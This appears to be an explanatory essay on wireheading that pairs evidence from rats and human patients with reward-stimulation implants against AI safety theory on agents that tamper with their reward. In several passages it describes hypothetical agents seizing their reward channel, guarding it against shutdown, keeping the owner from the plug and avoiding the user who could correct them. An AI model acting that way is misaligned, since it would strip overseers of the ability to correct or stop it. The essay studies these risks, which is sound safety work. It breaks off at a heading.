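# What reward-circuit interventions in humans reveal about agents that can change their own reward

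## Reward circuits and the ways doctors and patients alter them

Wireheading means obtaining reward by acting directly on the system that registers it, instead of doing what normally earns it. The word comes from science fiction, where characters run a wire into the brain's pleasure centres, and artificial intelligence researchers now use it for programs that tamper with their own scores. Both uses raise the question of what an agent, meaning anything that pursues goals, would do if it could set its own reward. It might drop everything else for the reward, satisfy itself and then do nothing, or carry on as before.

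Philosophers and computer scientists have mostly relied on theory to argue about agents that can change their own reward. Since the 1950s, some people have had partial control over their own reward systems. Psychiatrists gave a few patients a button wired to the reward system. Surgeons now implant stimulators in or near it, people with addictions act on it with drugs, and others ask doctors for drugs that weaken a particular reward. These people already had aims, such as doing their work, raising children or quitting a habit, so we can look at what happened to those aims afterwards. They are imperfect stand-ins for a machine that rewrites itself, since most were ill and none could redesign the circuit at will, but they had complicated goals and there are records of what they did.

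Suppose a cook tastes her soup, finds it good, and a burst of activity in her brain makes her more likely to cook it the same way again. That burst is the reward signal, the quantity in a brain or a program that reinforces behaviour at a given moment. Her reward function is the rule that determines how big a burst she gets from salt, fat or a guest's praise. Her prior goals are whatever she was pursuing before anyone altered the signal or the function, such as keeping her restaurant open. A button that set off the burst would give her the signal without any soup. A pill that made tap water as rewarding as broth would change the function. In either case, we would still have to find out whether she would open her restaurant the next morning.

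Textbook models of learning put the same idea in one line. An action has a learned value V, the agent acts and receives a reward r, and the value moves toward what it received:

new V = V + α(r − V)

Here α is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the speed of learning. If the cook expected 4 from the soup and got 6, and α is 0.5, the value of cooking it rises to 5. An electrode can push r up by brute force. A drug can alter how much r a given event yields. Brain damage may leave r alone and disturb V, or the use the person makes of it. (Recordings from dopamine cells, the cells most closely tied to reward learning, fit the term in brackets better than r by itself, which is why a familiar soup stirs them less than a surprising one.)

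### The circuit

The reward circuit is a set of linked brain areas that drives people to seek rewards and learn from them. A small group of cells in the midbrain, at the top of the brainstem, makes dopamine, a chemical messenger. Many of these cells' fibres run forward through the medial forebrain bundle, which lies along the base of the brain, to the nucleus accumbens in the lower forebrain and on to the prefrontal cortex, which handles planning. Other fibres in the bundle run in the opposite direction. The septal area, near the midline of the forebrain, also sends fibres into the bundle.

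The subthalamic nucleus is a lens-shaped structure a few millimetres across. It is part of a neighbouring network that selects and suppresses movements. Surgeons stimulate it to treat Parkinson's disease, in which midbrain dopamine cells die. Parts of it also connect with areas involved in motivation and mood, so stimulation can affect these as well as movement.

Dopamine is only one part of the brain's reward circuitry. In the rat, the medial forebrain bundle has at least 50 components (Pallikaras and Shizgal, 2022, *The Convergence Model of Brain Reward Circuitry*), and anatomists still argue about the matching structure in humans. An electrode in the bundle mostly excites thick, insulated fibres that carry no dopamine, because the thin dopamine fibres need far more current to fire. For decades the usual explanation was that the thick fibres send signals to the dopamine cells in series.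 Pallikaras and Shizgal think newer experiments rule this out, and propose that the two sets of fibres reach the systems controlling behaviour by separate routes that meet further on.

### Rats with a lever

The discovery that animals will work to stimulate this circuit began with a misplaced electrode. James Olds, a psychologist newly arrived at McGill University in Montreal, wanted to put an electrode in a rat's midbrain but had little practice at the surgery. According to Norgren (2015), in *James Olds and Pleasure in the Brain*, an X-ray showed that the tip had ended up well forward of its target. The rat kept returning to the spot on the table where Olds had last switched on the current, but it died before anyone could examine its brain. Peter Milner, the graduate student who had taught Olds the technique, built a box with a lever so that rats could deliver the current themselves, a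 behaviour researchers call self-stimulation. Olds and Milner (1954) published the results in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area*.

*James Olds* (Thompson, 1999) reprints Olds's recollections of two observations. A rat that had gone 24 hours without food ran down an alley toward a dish of mash, but it stopped every time at the halfway point, where it received a pulse of current, and never went on to eat. When Olds cut the current to the first rat in the lever box, it pressed about seven more times and went to sleep. The pull of the stimulation was stronger than hunger, and it faded within minutes once pressing no longer delivered current.

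Rats' drive to stimulate themselves depended on where the electrode sat. In *Self-Stimulation of the Brain* (1958), Olds reported that rats sought the current at 36 of 76 electrode sites and avoided it at 11. Some rats with electrodes toward the back of the hypothalamus, a region the medial forebrain bundle runs through, pressed the lever 5,000 times an hour, while others with electrodes at the front of the brain pressed it about 200 times. One rat pressed more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and started again. Well-fed rats crossed an electrified grid to reach the lever, tolerating far more painful foot shocks than hungry rats would for food.

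Other rats limited how much they stimulated themselves. A rat with an electrode in the septal area that pressed 1,000 times when it had the lever for one hour a day pressed only about 1,000 times in total when it had the lever all day. The effect of the current could also depend on hormones. A castrated male with an electrode in another forebrain site pressed eagerly for a low current while injected testosterone was in its blood, but ignored even a much higher current once the hormone was gone.

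Stein and Ray (1959) let rats control the strength of the current as well as its timing. Both levers delivered the same brief train of pulses, but one also raised the current slightly for the next press and the other lowered it slightly. A rat seeking the largest possible dose would have stayed on the first lever. The two rats whose records they plotted, one over four hours and the other over six, switched back and forth and held the current within a fairly narrow band. They may have been avoiding unpleasant stimulation rather than declining more reward, because a stronger current spreads further and can reach neighbouring tissue where stimulation is unpleasant.

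### What it took for rats to starve

Popular accounts of a rat pressing a lever until it starves, with food in easy reach, tend to leave out the feeding schedule. The classic report, *Effects of the availability of rewarding septal and hypothalamic stimulation* (Routtenberg and Lindy, 1965), concerned rats that the experimenters were already keeping short of food. *The self-deprivation phenomenon* (Rossi and Stutz, 1978) reports a later experiment that shows how such a set-up works.

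The experimenters used 16 rats that had already learned to press a lever for stimulation. Each rat could get food only by pressing a second lever during one 30-minute session a day. Once the rats' weights were stable, the experimenters turned on the stimulation lever during the same sessions for four days, so time spent pressing for stimulation left less time to eat. Eight rats almost entirely neglected food, while the other eight kept eating. In a separate round with water in place of food, the rats split in exactly the same way.

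All eight that went without food had electrodes in the medial forebrain bundle or in the midbrain area where its fibres converge, and they had pressed much faster for stimulation from the start. None of the eight that kept eating had an electrode in the bundle. Rossi and Stutz say they could not separate the effect of the electrode's site from that of the reward's strength, but the distinction matters little here.

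As a control, the experimenters recorded the exact pattern of pulses each rat gave itself and later played it back into its brain while only the food lever worked. The rats ate as much as before, even though they were getting the same stimulation without having to press for it. So the current had not switched off their hunger. They had been choosing a strong, immediate reward over a small pellet. They also had no way of learning that this choice, kept up for long enough, would kill them.

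A feeding schedule this tight is dangerous even without an electrode. *Self-Starvation in the Rat* (Boakes, 2007) describes a 1967 experiment in which ten rats had food for one hour a day and a running wheel for the rest of the time. They ran more and more, ate too little, and lost so much weight that the experimenters had to remove all ten within two weeks. The cause differs somewhat from the electrode case, because running dulls a rat's appetite for hours and slows its adjustment to a single daytime meal. Rats in this state recover within days if experimenters remove the wheel or give them unlimited food.

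Furlanetti, Döbrössy and colleagues (2015), in *Feasibility and Safety of Continuous and Chronic Bilateral Deep Brain Stimulation*, removed the food restriction. They stimulated the medial forebrain bundle of 12 rats continuously for three to six weeks, with food and water always in the cage. The rats explored more at first, ate about a quarter less, and lost 4 to 6% of their weight. They were back at their starting weight after 16 to 25 days, with the current still on. Furlanetti and colleagues say this refutes the old idea that stimulation of the bundle overrides the need to eat. That goes too far, because these rats had no lever and so never had to choose between stimulation and food. The result does agree with Rossi and Stutz's tapes that the current alone leaves appetite more or less intact, and that eating suffers when the animal has to spend its feeding time earning the current.

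### How the interventions differ

Deep brain stimulation (DBS) resembles the Freiburg rats' treatment much more than the lever box. A surgeon passes a thin lead through a small hole in the skull until the metal contacts near its tip sit in the chosen area, usually on both sides of the brain. A wire under the skin connects the lead to a battery-powered pulse generator in the chest. At later visits, a clinician chooses which contacts to use and how strong, long and frequent the pulses should be, often around 130 a second. The pulses then arrive day and night, whatever the patient is doing, though some patients get a handheld controller that lets them switch the device off or adjust it within limits set by the clinic.

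How deep brain stimulation helps is still disputed. Its electrical pulses excite fibres near the contact and send activity along them, but they can also mask the firing pattern of nearby cells. In the subthalamic nucleus, the benefit for Parkinson's disease looks much like that of destroying the tissue. In a bundle of fibres, excitation seems more likely to explain the benefit.

Unearned stimulation can still steer behaviour, at least briefly. Pallikaras and Shizgal describe thirsty rats that received free pulses before choosing between two arms of a maze. The rats went to the arm that offered more stimulation if they chose straight after the pulses, but to the arm with water if they chose after a long delay.

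Drugs spread through the whole brain, whereas an electrode acts on a few cubic millimetres. People with Parkinson's disease take levodopa, which the brain converts into dopamine, or dopamine agonists, which act directly on dopamine receptors. These drugs work for hours at a time, and patients do not trigger each rise in dopamine activity with a separate act, as they would by pressing a lever to deliver a pulse.

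Addictive drugs do have that link between act and effect, because people take each dose themselves and injected heroin or cocaine acts quickly. The drugs also change how the circuit responds to other things. A rat on such a drug will press a lever for a weaker current than before, which the review *Fischer 344 and Lewis Rat Strains as a Model of Genetic Vulnerability* treats as a sign that the drug makes stimulation more rewarding. With morphine, according to *Heroin and its metabolites*, this effect does not wear off even after several weeks of intermittent, rising doses.

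Pallikaras and Shizgal give a good reason to be careful with that inference. A rat may press for a weaker current because the current now registers more strongly, because the lever feels like less work, or because the alternatives have lost their appeal. To tell these explanations apart, Shizgal's group varied both the frequency of the pulses and the time a rat had to hold the lever down to earn them. If a drug amplified the incoming signal, rats would settle for a lower frequency. When the group gave ten rats a drug that keeps dopamine active for longer, seven changed how long they would hold the lever, and none showed a reliable shift in frequency. A dopamine blocker produced the same kind of result in five of six rats. So these drugs seem to act after the brain has registered the size of the reward, changing how much the animal will do to get it.

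Drugs that block reward work by occupying a receptor without activating it. Naltrexone does this at opioid receptors, so heroin has little effect on someone who has taken naltrexone. Antipsychotic drugs do it at dopamine receptors. Olds tried one of them, chlorpromazine, on self-stimulating rats. The drug completely stopped one rat, with an electrode at the back of the hypothalamus, from pressing the lever, but barely slowed another whose electrode was further forward. This suggests that the drug had a more specific effect than making rats drowsy.

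A stroke or carbon monoxide poisoning can cause lesions, or areas of destroyed tissue, in the reward circuit or the areas it connects with. Surgeons have also sometimes destroyed small targets on purpose. Clinicians can't adjust a lesion as they can a stimulator, which they can turn down for an afternoon to see what changes.

### Five questions to ask of each case

The cases in the following sections vary so much that describing only what a patient did can be misleading. Five questions help in interpreting them.

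1. Who held the control? The same pulses ruined a rat's meals when it pressed for them and left its eating alone when they came off a tape. A patient whose psychiatrist sets the stimulator has not turned down the chance to press a button, because nobody offered one.

2. Did the dose have a ceiling? Clinics cap the current, and drug users run out of money. If a person stops at the limit, it is hard to know where they would have stopped without it.

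3. What did the intervention change: the reward signal, the person's sensitivity to it, or the values they had already learned? As Shizgal's rats show, behaviour alone may not settle this, and many patients had more than one of these changed at once.

4. How active did the person stay? A rat pressing 2,000 times an hour has abandoned its other business, but it is far from idle. Someone who sits in a chair all day without wanting anything is in a different condition, even if both have stopped going to work.

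5. What became of the person's prior goals? To answer this, someone has to have recorded what the patient cared about before the operation or the first dose. Doctors usually measured symptoms, so the answer often has to come from a remark about a job or a marriage.

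## Three predictions about an agent that can change its own reward

Suppose a machine that sorts parts in a workshop earns a reward of 0.6, on a scale from 0 to 1, for each step of sorting. It then finds a button that gives it a reward of 1 for each step it spends pressing. Theorists have made three predictions about what a capable agent would do next. The first, redirection, is that it would turn its efforts to getting and protecting the reward. The second, idleness, is that it would satisfy itself and stop doing anything else. The third, goal retention, is that it would keep its prior goals and either leave its reward alone or change it to serve those goals.

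Comparing the options takes a little arithmetic, because each one pays out over many steps. Suppose the machine counts a reward one step away as worth 0.9 of the same reward now, a reward two steps away as worth 0.81, and so on. The 0.9 is its discount factor, a measure of patience. A steady reward of r per step then adds up to

r + 0.9r + 0.81r + … = r / (1 − 0.9) = 10r

Sorting for good is therefore worth 6, and pressing for good is worth 10.

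### Redirection

A machine that maximizes its reward presses the button because 10 is more than 6. Most of the theory behind redirection is about whether a more realistic setting would stop the machine from pressing, and what the machine would then do to keep the button.

Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), gave each of four idealised agents a "delusion box", a device between the agent and the world that the agent can program to replace its observations. At first the box passes everything through unchanged. The agents have unlimited computing power and learn about their world as they go. They differ only in what they try to maximise.

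One of them is a reinforcement-learning agent, which maximises reward. Its reward arrives as part of what it observes, so it programs the box to show a reward of 1 for ever. To do this, it has to believe that the box exists. If the box exists, using it gives a reward of 1 per step, while ignoring it gives an average of r̄. If it doesn't exist, the agent could have received at most 1 per step by doing something else. Ring and Orseau calculate that the agent will use the box once its confidence that the box exists passes 1/(2 − r̄), if not sooner. For the sorting machine, whose average reward is 0.6, that threshold is about 71%.

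Two of the other agents also use the box. One has a goal, but Ring and Orseau define the goal by what the agent observes, so the agent can meet it by faking the right observations. The other tries to predict its own observations and uses the box to make them perfectly predictable. Only an agent that seeks knowledge has no lasting use for the box, because it learns nothing about the outside world from invented observations. Having a goal therefore doesn't protect an agent from wireheading if the agent can meet the goal by changing what it sees.

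Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, calls the delusion box a precise analogy for the lever that Olds and Milner gave their rats. Ring and Orseau compare the box to drug use, but their reward-maximising agent overwrites only its reward, so it can still see the world and reason about it as well as before. The agents that fake their observations can no longer see the world, which Ring and Orseau think is closer to what happens to people.

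An agent that can still reason can foresee that somebody might take the box away. In the second half of their paper, Ring and Orseau let the world rewrite the agent's program. In their simplest case, the world can replace the agent with a "simpleton" that always does the same thing, and set its reward to 0. The agent receives a reward of 1 for exactly as long as its original program is running. Maximising reward then means keeping that program running, so the agent behaves just like one built only to survive.

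The workshop example shows the same shift. Suppose the button has a 95% chance of surviving each step, and losing it ends all reward, perhaps because the owner scraps the machine. The value V of pressing is now this step's reward plus the discounted chance of being able to carry on:

V = 1 + 0.9 × 0.95 × V, so V ≈ 6.9

That still beats sorting. But suppose the machine can also guard the button, which lowers its reward by 0.1 per step and makes the button completely safe. It then gets 0.9 per step, or 9 in total, so it guards the button. In a real workshop, that could mean locking the door or keeping the owner away from the plug.

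An agent could also change the rule that turns events into reward. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) treats this as a separate problem, and counts Olds's rats, patients with electrodes and pleasure-giving drugs as existing examples. It illustrates the problem with a small grid on which an agent can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The user wants diamonds, but the reward function initially rewards rocks. If the agent visits the user's square, the user corrects the function. Two other squares let the agent switch the reward for rocks or for diamonds between −1 and +1. The best plan for an ordinary reward maximiser is to set both to +1 and collect everything, so it keeps working, but what it collects no longer depends on what the user wanted.

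Everitt and colleagues say only that such an agent "may" have a reason to tamper. Their method uses diagrams of what can affect what, and these can rule out a reason to tamper but can't prove that one exists.

Designers may not be able to avoid all this by making the reward stand for something they care about. In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue that an agent that learns its goal from rewards can't distinguish the reward signal from what it represents. Cohen explains the problem with a thought experiment in a podcast interview, Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. A magic box displays how good the world is as a number between 0 and 1, and a camera reads the number and sends it to the agent as its reward.

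Everything that has happened so far fits two theories. The agent's reward might depend on the number on the box, or on the number the camera sees. A capable agent will want to know which is right, and it can find out by holding a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera. The reward matches the number on the paper, so from then on the agent has reason to control what the camera sees and to remove anything that could ever get in the way.

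One of the interviewers suggests showing the agent some papers during training and telling it that those rewards don't count. Cohen replies that the agent could instead learn "the number the camera sees, unless someone has pressed the button that cancels it", which also fits the evidence. He would like to see people investigate whether training can bias an agent strongly enough against such theories. He also doubts that the agent would ever feel safe enough to stop protecting its reward, because it would still act to cut its chance of losing it from one in a million to one in ten million. The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* says that a sufficiently advanced agent would therefore outcompete people for resources such as energy, leaving none for growing food.

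Cohen acknowledges that this argument rests on several assumptions. The agent has to be at least as good as people at guessing where its reward comes from, and it has to plan sensibly about what is worth finding out. It can't start with a strong bias toward the harmless theory. Experiments have to have little downside for the agent, and taking control has to be possible. A chess program violates the assumption about bias, because "I get reward for winning" is far simpler than a theory about a computer on planet Earth. Cohen has also designed an agent that violates the assumption about planning, which he thinks could make it safe.

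A deeper objection is that all these arguments start from an agent that aims at reward. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a question posted on an online forum, describes a dispute about when that is true. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2022 that training an agent with reward doesn't by itself make the agent want reward. Reward strengthens whatever thoughts and decisions led up to it. If a trainer rewards a robot for putting rubbish in a bin, the robot's thoughts about rubbish and bins get stronger. The robot may later learn that a button controls the reward, but its training has given it no particular reason to care. The learning equation fits this view, because nothing in it makes the agent want reward itself.

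The writer Gwern Branwen answered that reward is the target for a broad range of learning methods. An agent that chooses plans by predicting their future reward, as Ring and Orseau's does, aims at reward by design. An agent trained by simpler methods might also learn to plan this way. In a related reply, Cohen imagines an agent that plays one video game 50 times and then moves on to a new one. Habits from earlier games will help only to a limited extent, and to do really well the agent has to work out what earns reward in each new game.

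People disagree partly because they have different kinds of agent in mind. Redirection is most convincing for an agent that understands where its reward comes from and plans to get more of it, and much less convincing for one that mostly repeats what has worked before. Humans do both, so we can't predict from theory alone how a person with an electrode would behave.

### Idleness

The best-known statement of the idleness prediction is the "Lebowski theorem", which the cognitive scientist Joscha Bach proposed as a joke in a tweet. It is named after the film *The Big Lebowski*, whose hero does as little as he can. According to the theorem, a superintelligent AI will never take on a task that is harder than hacking its own reward function. The blog post *The Lebowski Theorem of Machine Superintelligence* presents this as an answer to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who imagined an AI that turns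 the Earth into paperclips because its goal is to make them. Bach's AI would notice how much work that was, change itself to stop caring about paperclips, and then idle.

The blog post also quotes an earlier version of the idea from Stanisław Lem's 1971 novel *The Futurological Congress*. In the novel's future, a dim machine does as it is told, but a clever one first considers whether doing the task or avoiding it would be easier. Some machines pretend to be stupid so that people will leave them alone.

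An AI that wants only reward has no reason to turn a planet into paperclips if it can give itself the same reward directly. Making the paperclips would take factories, raw materials and a way to defeat everyone who objected, whereas changing its own reward might take only an edit to one number in its memory. Any agent clever enough to convert the planet should also be able to make that edit, and would probably discover it much earlier.

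Redirection makes the same prediction up to this point but differs on what happens next. Cohen considers an agent that sets the memory cell holding its reward to the maximum and does nothing else. The agent can foresee that someone will shut it down the next day, so this plan would not be good enough under any theory of its reward. An agent that enjoys its reward still has a reason to protect the supply, as the sorting machine did when it guarded its button.

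The strength of that reason depends on the discount factor and on how much reward the machine gives up to guard the button. At a discount factor of 0.9, guarding is worthwhile only if it reduces the machine's reward by less than about 0.31 per step. Above that, the machine presses the button and leaves it unguarded. The table shows what happens when other details change too. In every row, an unguarded button has a 95% chance of surviving each step.

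| Discount factor | If the button is lost | Cost of guarding | Value of sorting | Value of pressing only | Value of pressing and guarding | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | All reward ends | 0.1 | 6 | 6.9 | 9 | Press and guard |
| 0.9 | All reward ends | 0.4 | 6 | 6.9 | 6 | Press only |
| 0.9 | Machine goes back to sorting | 0.1 | 6 | 8.8 | 9 | Press and guard, narrowly |
| 0.5 | All reward ends | 0.1 | 1.2 | 1.9 | 1.8 | Press only |
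| 0.99 | All reward ends | 0.5 | 60 | 16.8 | 50 | Sort |

Patience strongly affects whether the machine guards the button. The machine with a discount factor of 0.5 gives future reward so little weight that it doesn't guard the button, even when it would give up little by doing so. It is about as close as this example comes to Bach's AI. Cohen and colleagues discuss this short-sightedness, which they call myopia, as one possible way to make advanced agents safer.

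The machine in the bottom row has reward as its only goal and gives great weight to future reward. It goes back to sorting because using an unguarded button is too risky and guarding the button would take too many resources. An observer might wrongly conclude that it had kept its prior goal. A person who ignored a stimulation button because they expected the doctor to take it away could give the same impression.

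The Lebowski theorem also assumes that effort is unpleasant, as it usually is for people, who get tired and bored. A program has no aversion to effort unless its designers build one in, and Cohen says it is unclear how they would do that. Without one, the agent may keep strengthening its defences for a tiny gain in safety.

Those who predict idleness can reply that the agent could go further and rewrite its reward function to give the maximum score whatever happens. Everitt and colleagues note that an agent that already gets the maximum in every situation has no reason to tamper with its reward. By the same logic, it has no reason to prefer any outcome to another. If being switched off also scores the maximum, it won't even protect itself.

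But the agent has to choose this change before it takes effect. If it is a careful planner that predicts how much reward it will actually receive, it will see that it would receive none after being switched off, and it will deal with that danger first. It could also try to rewrite its predictions so that it no longer expected anyone to switch it off. But it would judge that plan by its present predictions, and see that the rewrite wouldn't stop anyone from doing so. So a careful planner is unlikely to become idle. Idleness is more plausible for an agent that changes itself without thinking ahead, or that can no longer think properly once the reward is high.

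The human experience of drugs makes that last possibility easy to imagine, because people in the middle of an intense high can't think straight. In the forum thread *AGI and Wireheading*, Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how AI might resemble the brain, suggests that dopamine plays a part in ordinary thinking and that a flood of it gets in the way. If a machine worked like that, someone could easily turn it off, but if its thinking stayed clear however high its reward, it could take control of its off switch. Byrnes doesn't claim to know which is more likely.

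This version of the prediction is about what very high reward does to a mind, so evidence from people could help test it. But an inactive patient would support Bach's argument only if they felt satisfied, not if they felt that nothing was worth doing.

### Goal retention

Now suppose the sorting machine scores possible futures by the parts sorted in them. It predicts that pressing the button would give a reward of 1, or even 100, but would sort no parts. It scores a future of pressing the button at 0 and a future of sorting at 6, so it keeps sorting.

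This is the simplest version of an argument that the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro made in 2008. As Everitt and colleagues report it, an agent will want to preserve its reward function so that its future actions keep serving what it values now. Its future self might be very happy with a different function, but the present agent decides whether to change it.

Everitt and colleagues turn the idea into a design that they call current-reward-function optimisation. They trace it to Jürgen Schmidhuber, who in 2007 was designing agents that could rewrite any part of their own code. An ordinary reward maximiser scores each step of an imagined future with whatever reward function will be in force by then. An agent of the new type scores every step with the function it has now:

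ordinary agent: add up R_then(state) over all future steps

current-reward-function agent: add up R_now(state) over all future steps

The ordinary agent can raise its total reward by changing its reward function, whereas the change adds nothing by itself for the other agent, although it could still affect what that agent does later.

The agent's behaviour depends on whether it takes that later effect into account, as the grid of rocks and diamonds shows. The function there starts out wrongly rewarding rocks. An agent that plans ahead predicts that a new function would make it stop collecting them. It therefore avoids the squares that change the rewards, but also the user, the one person who could have corrected its goal, and it piles up rocks. An agent that ignores the later effect doesn't go out of its way to avoid the user, so it lets the user correct the function and ends up collecting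 diamonds.

Everitt and colleagues also describe an agent that tries to satisfy what the user really wants and treats the user's instructions as evidence of what that is. If it trusts the user, it goes straight to the user's square to find out what to collect. It welcomes the correction because the correction serves a goal it already has. A person who asks a doctor to weaken a craving might likewise be serving a goal they already have.

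The proof that a planning agent will want to preserve its function depends on three conditions. The function must not directly affect the rest of the world, must not give the agent information about what will happen, and must score only the state of the world, not the function itself. Everitt and colleagues point out that these conditions can fail. For instance, an agent might change its goals to convince others that it will cooperate with them. Human wants can fail the conditions too, because other people respond to what we want and we often care what kind of person we are.

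Hibbard says he doesn't become a methamphetamine addict because he can foresee that addiction would make him stop valuing his health and his relationship with his wife, both of which he cares about now. His goals concern the world as he understands it, so changing what he feels wouldn't achieve them. He concludes that designers should define an AI's goals in the same way, but notes that this only works if the agent has an accurate picture of the world. Someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer, for example, is in danger whatever their goals are. Hibbard's example describes the choice well, but only from the perspective of someone who hasn't taken the drug.

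Byrnes tries to explain how a brain could make that choice. He imagines that a person's reward system responds both to having a family and to direct electrical stimulation. Someone with a family would be horrified at the thought of neglecting it for an electrode, while someone already addicted to the electrode might be just as horrified to give it up for a family. He thinks the order of their experiences makes the difference, because past rewards have shaped what each of them wants.

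In his account, the part of the brain that learns from reward has no understanding of the world. It learns which thoughts came before a reward and gives those thoughts more pull in future. Someone who has never tried the electrode may know that it would be intensely rewarding, but that abstract knowledge has only a weak pull, and worries about the children can easily outweigh it.

The learning equation shows how quickly this could change. Suppose a woman who has never used an electrode has a learned value of 8 for an evening with her family and 0 for the electrode, even though she has read that it delivers a reward of 20. She goes home to her family. If someone then persuades her to try the electrode once, and her speed of learning α is 0.5, its learned value rises from 0 to 10, and the next evening she chooses it over her family. These numbers are invented, and a real choice involves more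 than comparing two learned values, but this is the kind of reversal Byrnes has in mind.

In *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, Byrnes adds a reason, which he calls "finders keepers", why people don't come to crave reward signals just by learning about the brain. A child discovers that sweets are rewarding and soon expects exactly the reward they bring. Years later, she learns that a signal in her brain accompanies the pleasure. By then the reward is no surprise, so the term r − V in the equation is zero, there is nothing left to learn, and her desire stays attached to sweets.

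He doesn't think this makes people immune to wireheading. He says almost everyone has a weak drive to wirehead, meaning they would like to feel better if nothing else changed, but very few have a strong one, meaning they care only about feeling better. Goal retention is therefore compatible with some use of a button, and predicts that people will fit it around the rest of their lives, as many do with wine.

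Turner also argues that if the rubbish-collecting robot understands that pressing the reward button would strengthen its tendency to press, it can foresee that it would end up pressing all day and leave the rubbish on the floor. It cares about the rubbish, so it leaves the button alone. Turner suggests that people usually avoid wireheading because they too care about things they would neglect if they did it.

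The obvious weakness of goal retention is the first trial, because an agent can only protect goals it already has, and only if it gets to choose whether to try the button. Byrnes himself says that once people have wireheaded, the learning system starts pushing the idea of wireheading into their minds "all the time", and they then become addicted. He expects that a "baby" AI with easy access to its reward would try it immediately and do nothing else from then on.

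We can calculate the expected loss from the first trial. If the sorting machine presses the button once, it loses 0.6 worth of parts from that step. Suppose there is also a 50% chance that one press turns it into a machine that only ever presses. All its later sorting is worth 5.4, so the expected loss is 0.6 + 2.7 = 3.3, more than half the total value of its sorting. That is a good reason not to experiment, but the machine has to know the risk in advance. Most people who try a drug don't know theirs, and a patient whose doctor switches on the current may not even know that there was a decision to make.

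Defenders can reply that an agent that knows it is vulnerable will act early. Suppose the machine has a 1% chance at every step of pressing the button by accident and never sorting again. This lowers the value of its future work from 6 to about 5.5. It would give up nearly 0.05 of its output per step, about a twelfth, to get rid of the button, while the reward-maximising machine would give something up to guard it. What each machine would give up, and for what, is perhaps the clearest sign of its goal.

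Byrnes also expects people to protect some wants and not others. He prefers chocolate ice cream to strawberry and wouldn't mind if his brain gradually reversed that preference, but he would mind very much if he stopped loving his children. He says that if he had a machine for editing his own brain, he would probably either try to make himself kinder and more helpful or be too frightened to use it. He is less confident about AI. If people waited until an AI was a self-aware "adult" before giving it access to its own reward, he thinks it might or might not wirehead.

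### Where the predictions differ

The predictions differ on facts we can check in people. One is whether access to reward takes over a person's behaviour. If someone could stimulate their own reward circuit whenever they liked, redirection and idleness both imply that stimulation would displace most of their other activities. Goal retention implies that they would use it occasionally and still go to work. A cap on the dose could hide this difference.

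We also need to know what the signal produces. The theories treat reward as a single number, but a pulse of current could make someone feel pleasure, crave another pulse, or stop feeling miserable. Bach's argument works best if the signal satisfies the person. If it mainly makes them want more, they may never be able to relax, and redirection becomes more likely. If it relieves despair, they may be more able to pursue the goals they already had.

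The idleness prediction differs from the other two mainly in holding that high reward stops activity. Under redirection, the agent stays very active but does everything to secure its reward, and under goal retention, it continues its ordinary activity. People with deep brain stimulators help test the idleness prediction because they don't have to keep busy earning the reward. If very high reward were enough to make people idle, some of them should have stopped bothering with other things.

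A further question is whether prior goals survive. Someone who still goes to work may not have kept their earlier goals, as the example of the patient machine that returned to sorting showed. It helps to know whether they keep pursuing a goal when doing so means giving up some of the new reward, and whether a goal that disappears comes back when the stimulation or the drug stops. The answer could change over time in the same person: on Byrnes's account, someone might fit goal retention perfectly until the first dose and redirection soon afterwards.

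The third prediction, goal retention, is that agents will choose changes that protect their goals. A machine that cared only about reward would never choose to weaken its reward unless it expected to gain more reward that way. A person who asks for a drug that stops heroin from working seems to fit this prediction. But they might be doing so to keep a job or avoid prison, so their reasons matter, and so does whether they stay on the treatment once the craving returns.

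## What people did when given a button to stimulate their own brains

Very few people have ever had a control that let them stimulate their own brains. One woman used hers more and more, resisted giving it up and neglected the rest of her life, as we would expect if access to reward takes over an agent's behaviour. A few other patients pressed eagerly, but in conditions that make their behaviour hard to interpret. A group of pain patients lived with similar implants with no reported trouble.

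### The Tulane experiments

Most of the early cases come from one department at Tulane University in New Orleans, where the psychiatrist Robert Heath and his colleagues began stimulating patients' brains in 1950, at first to treat schizophrenia. According to *The Tulane electrical brain stimulation program* (Baumeister, 2000), the programme lasted three decades and involved about 100 people. Many of the early patients came from the back wards of state mental hospitals. Heath was especially interested in the septal area, where Olds and Milner had found that rats would work to receive electrical stimulation.

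A technician in the next room usually controlled the stimulation, but Heath let some patients do it themselves. Hooper and Teresi (1986), in *The Orgasmic Brain*, describe a device that hooked onto the patient's belt and had three or four buttons, each connected to an electrode in a different part of the brain. The device counted the presses of each button. A man with narcolepsy had a stimulator with a counter for 17 weeks and most often pressed the button for a point in the septal area (HedWeb, *Toward a Psychocivilized Society*).

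In *Intracranial Self-Stimulation in Man*, Bishop, Elder and Heath (1963) adapted the lever box for a person. Their subject, a 35-year-old man with schizophrenia, had electrodes in eight brain structures, including the septal area and the amygdala, which is involved in fear and other emotions. Koivuniemi and Otto (2014) describe the procedure in *When “altering brain function” becomes “mind control”*. The experimenters classed each electrode as rewarding or aversive and gave the man a lever and a button, each of which controlled one electrode. During the experiment, they changed the current and which electrodes the lever and button controlled.

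Swapping the electrodes between the lever and the button is a useful control, because a man might favour the lever only because it is nearer or the doctor seems interested in it. If his preference moves to the button when the rewarding electrode does, the stimulation must be guiding him. Koivuniemi and Otto conclude that the stimulation clearly influenced his behaviour, so the basic finding in rats seems to carry over to at least one human.

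The experiment is much weaker evidence about his goals. He could only choose between a lever and a button, in sessions that other people had designed, so he had no other activities to give up for the current. He may not even have known what the controls did. Bishop and colleagues called him "clearly nonnormal" and never said that he had consented or understood the purpose of the experiment. Koivuniemi and Otto use the experiment as their plainest example of mind control, which they define as deliberately changing someone's behaviour through brain stimulation without their consent. He may have been learning by trial and error, as a rat would, whereas the agents in Ring and Orseau's theory use the delusion box because they have worked out what it does.

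### Patient B-19

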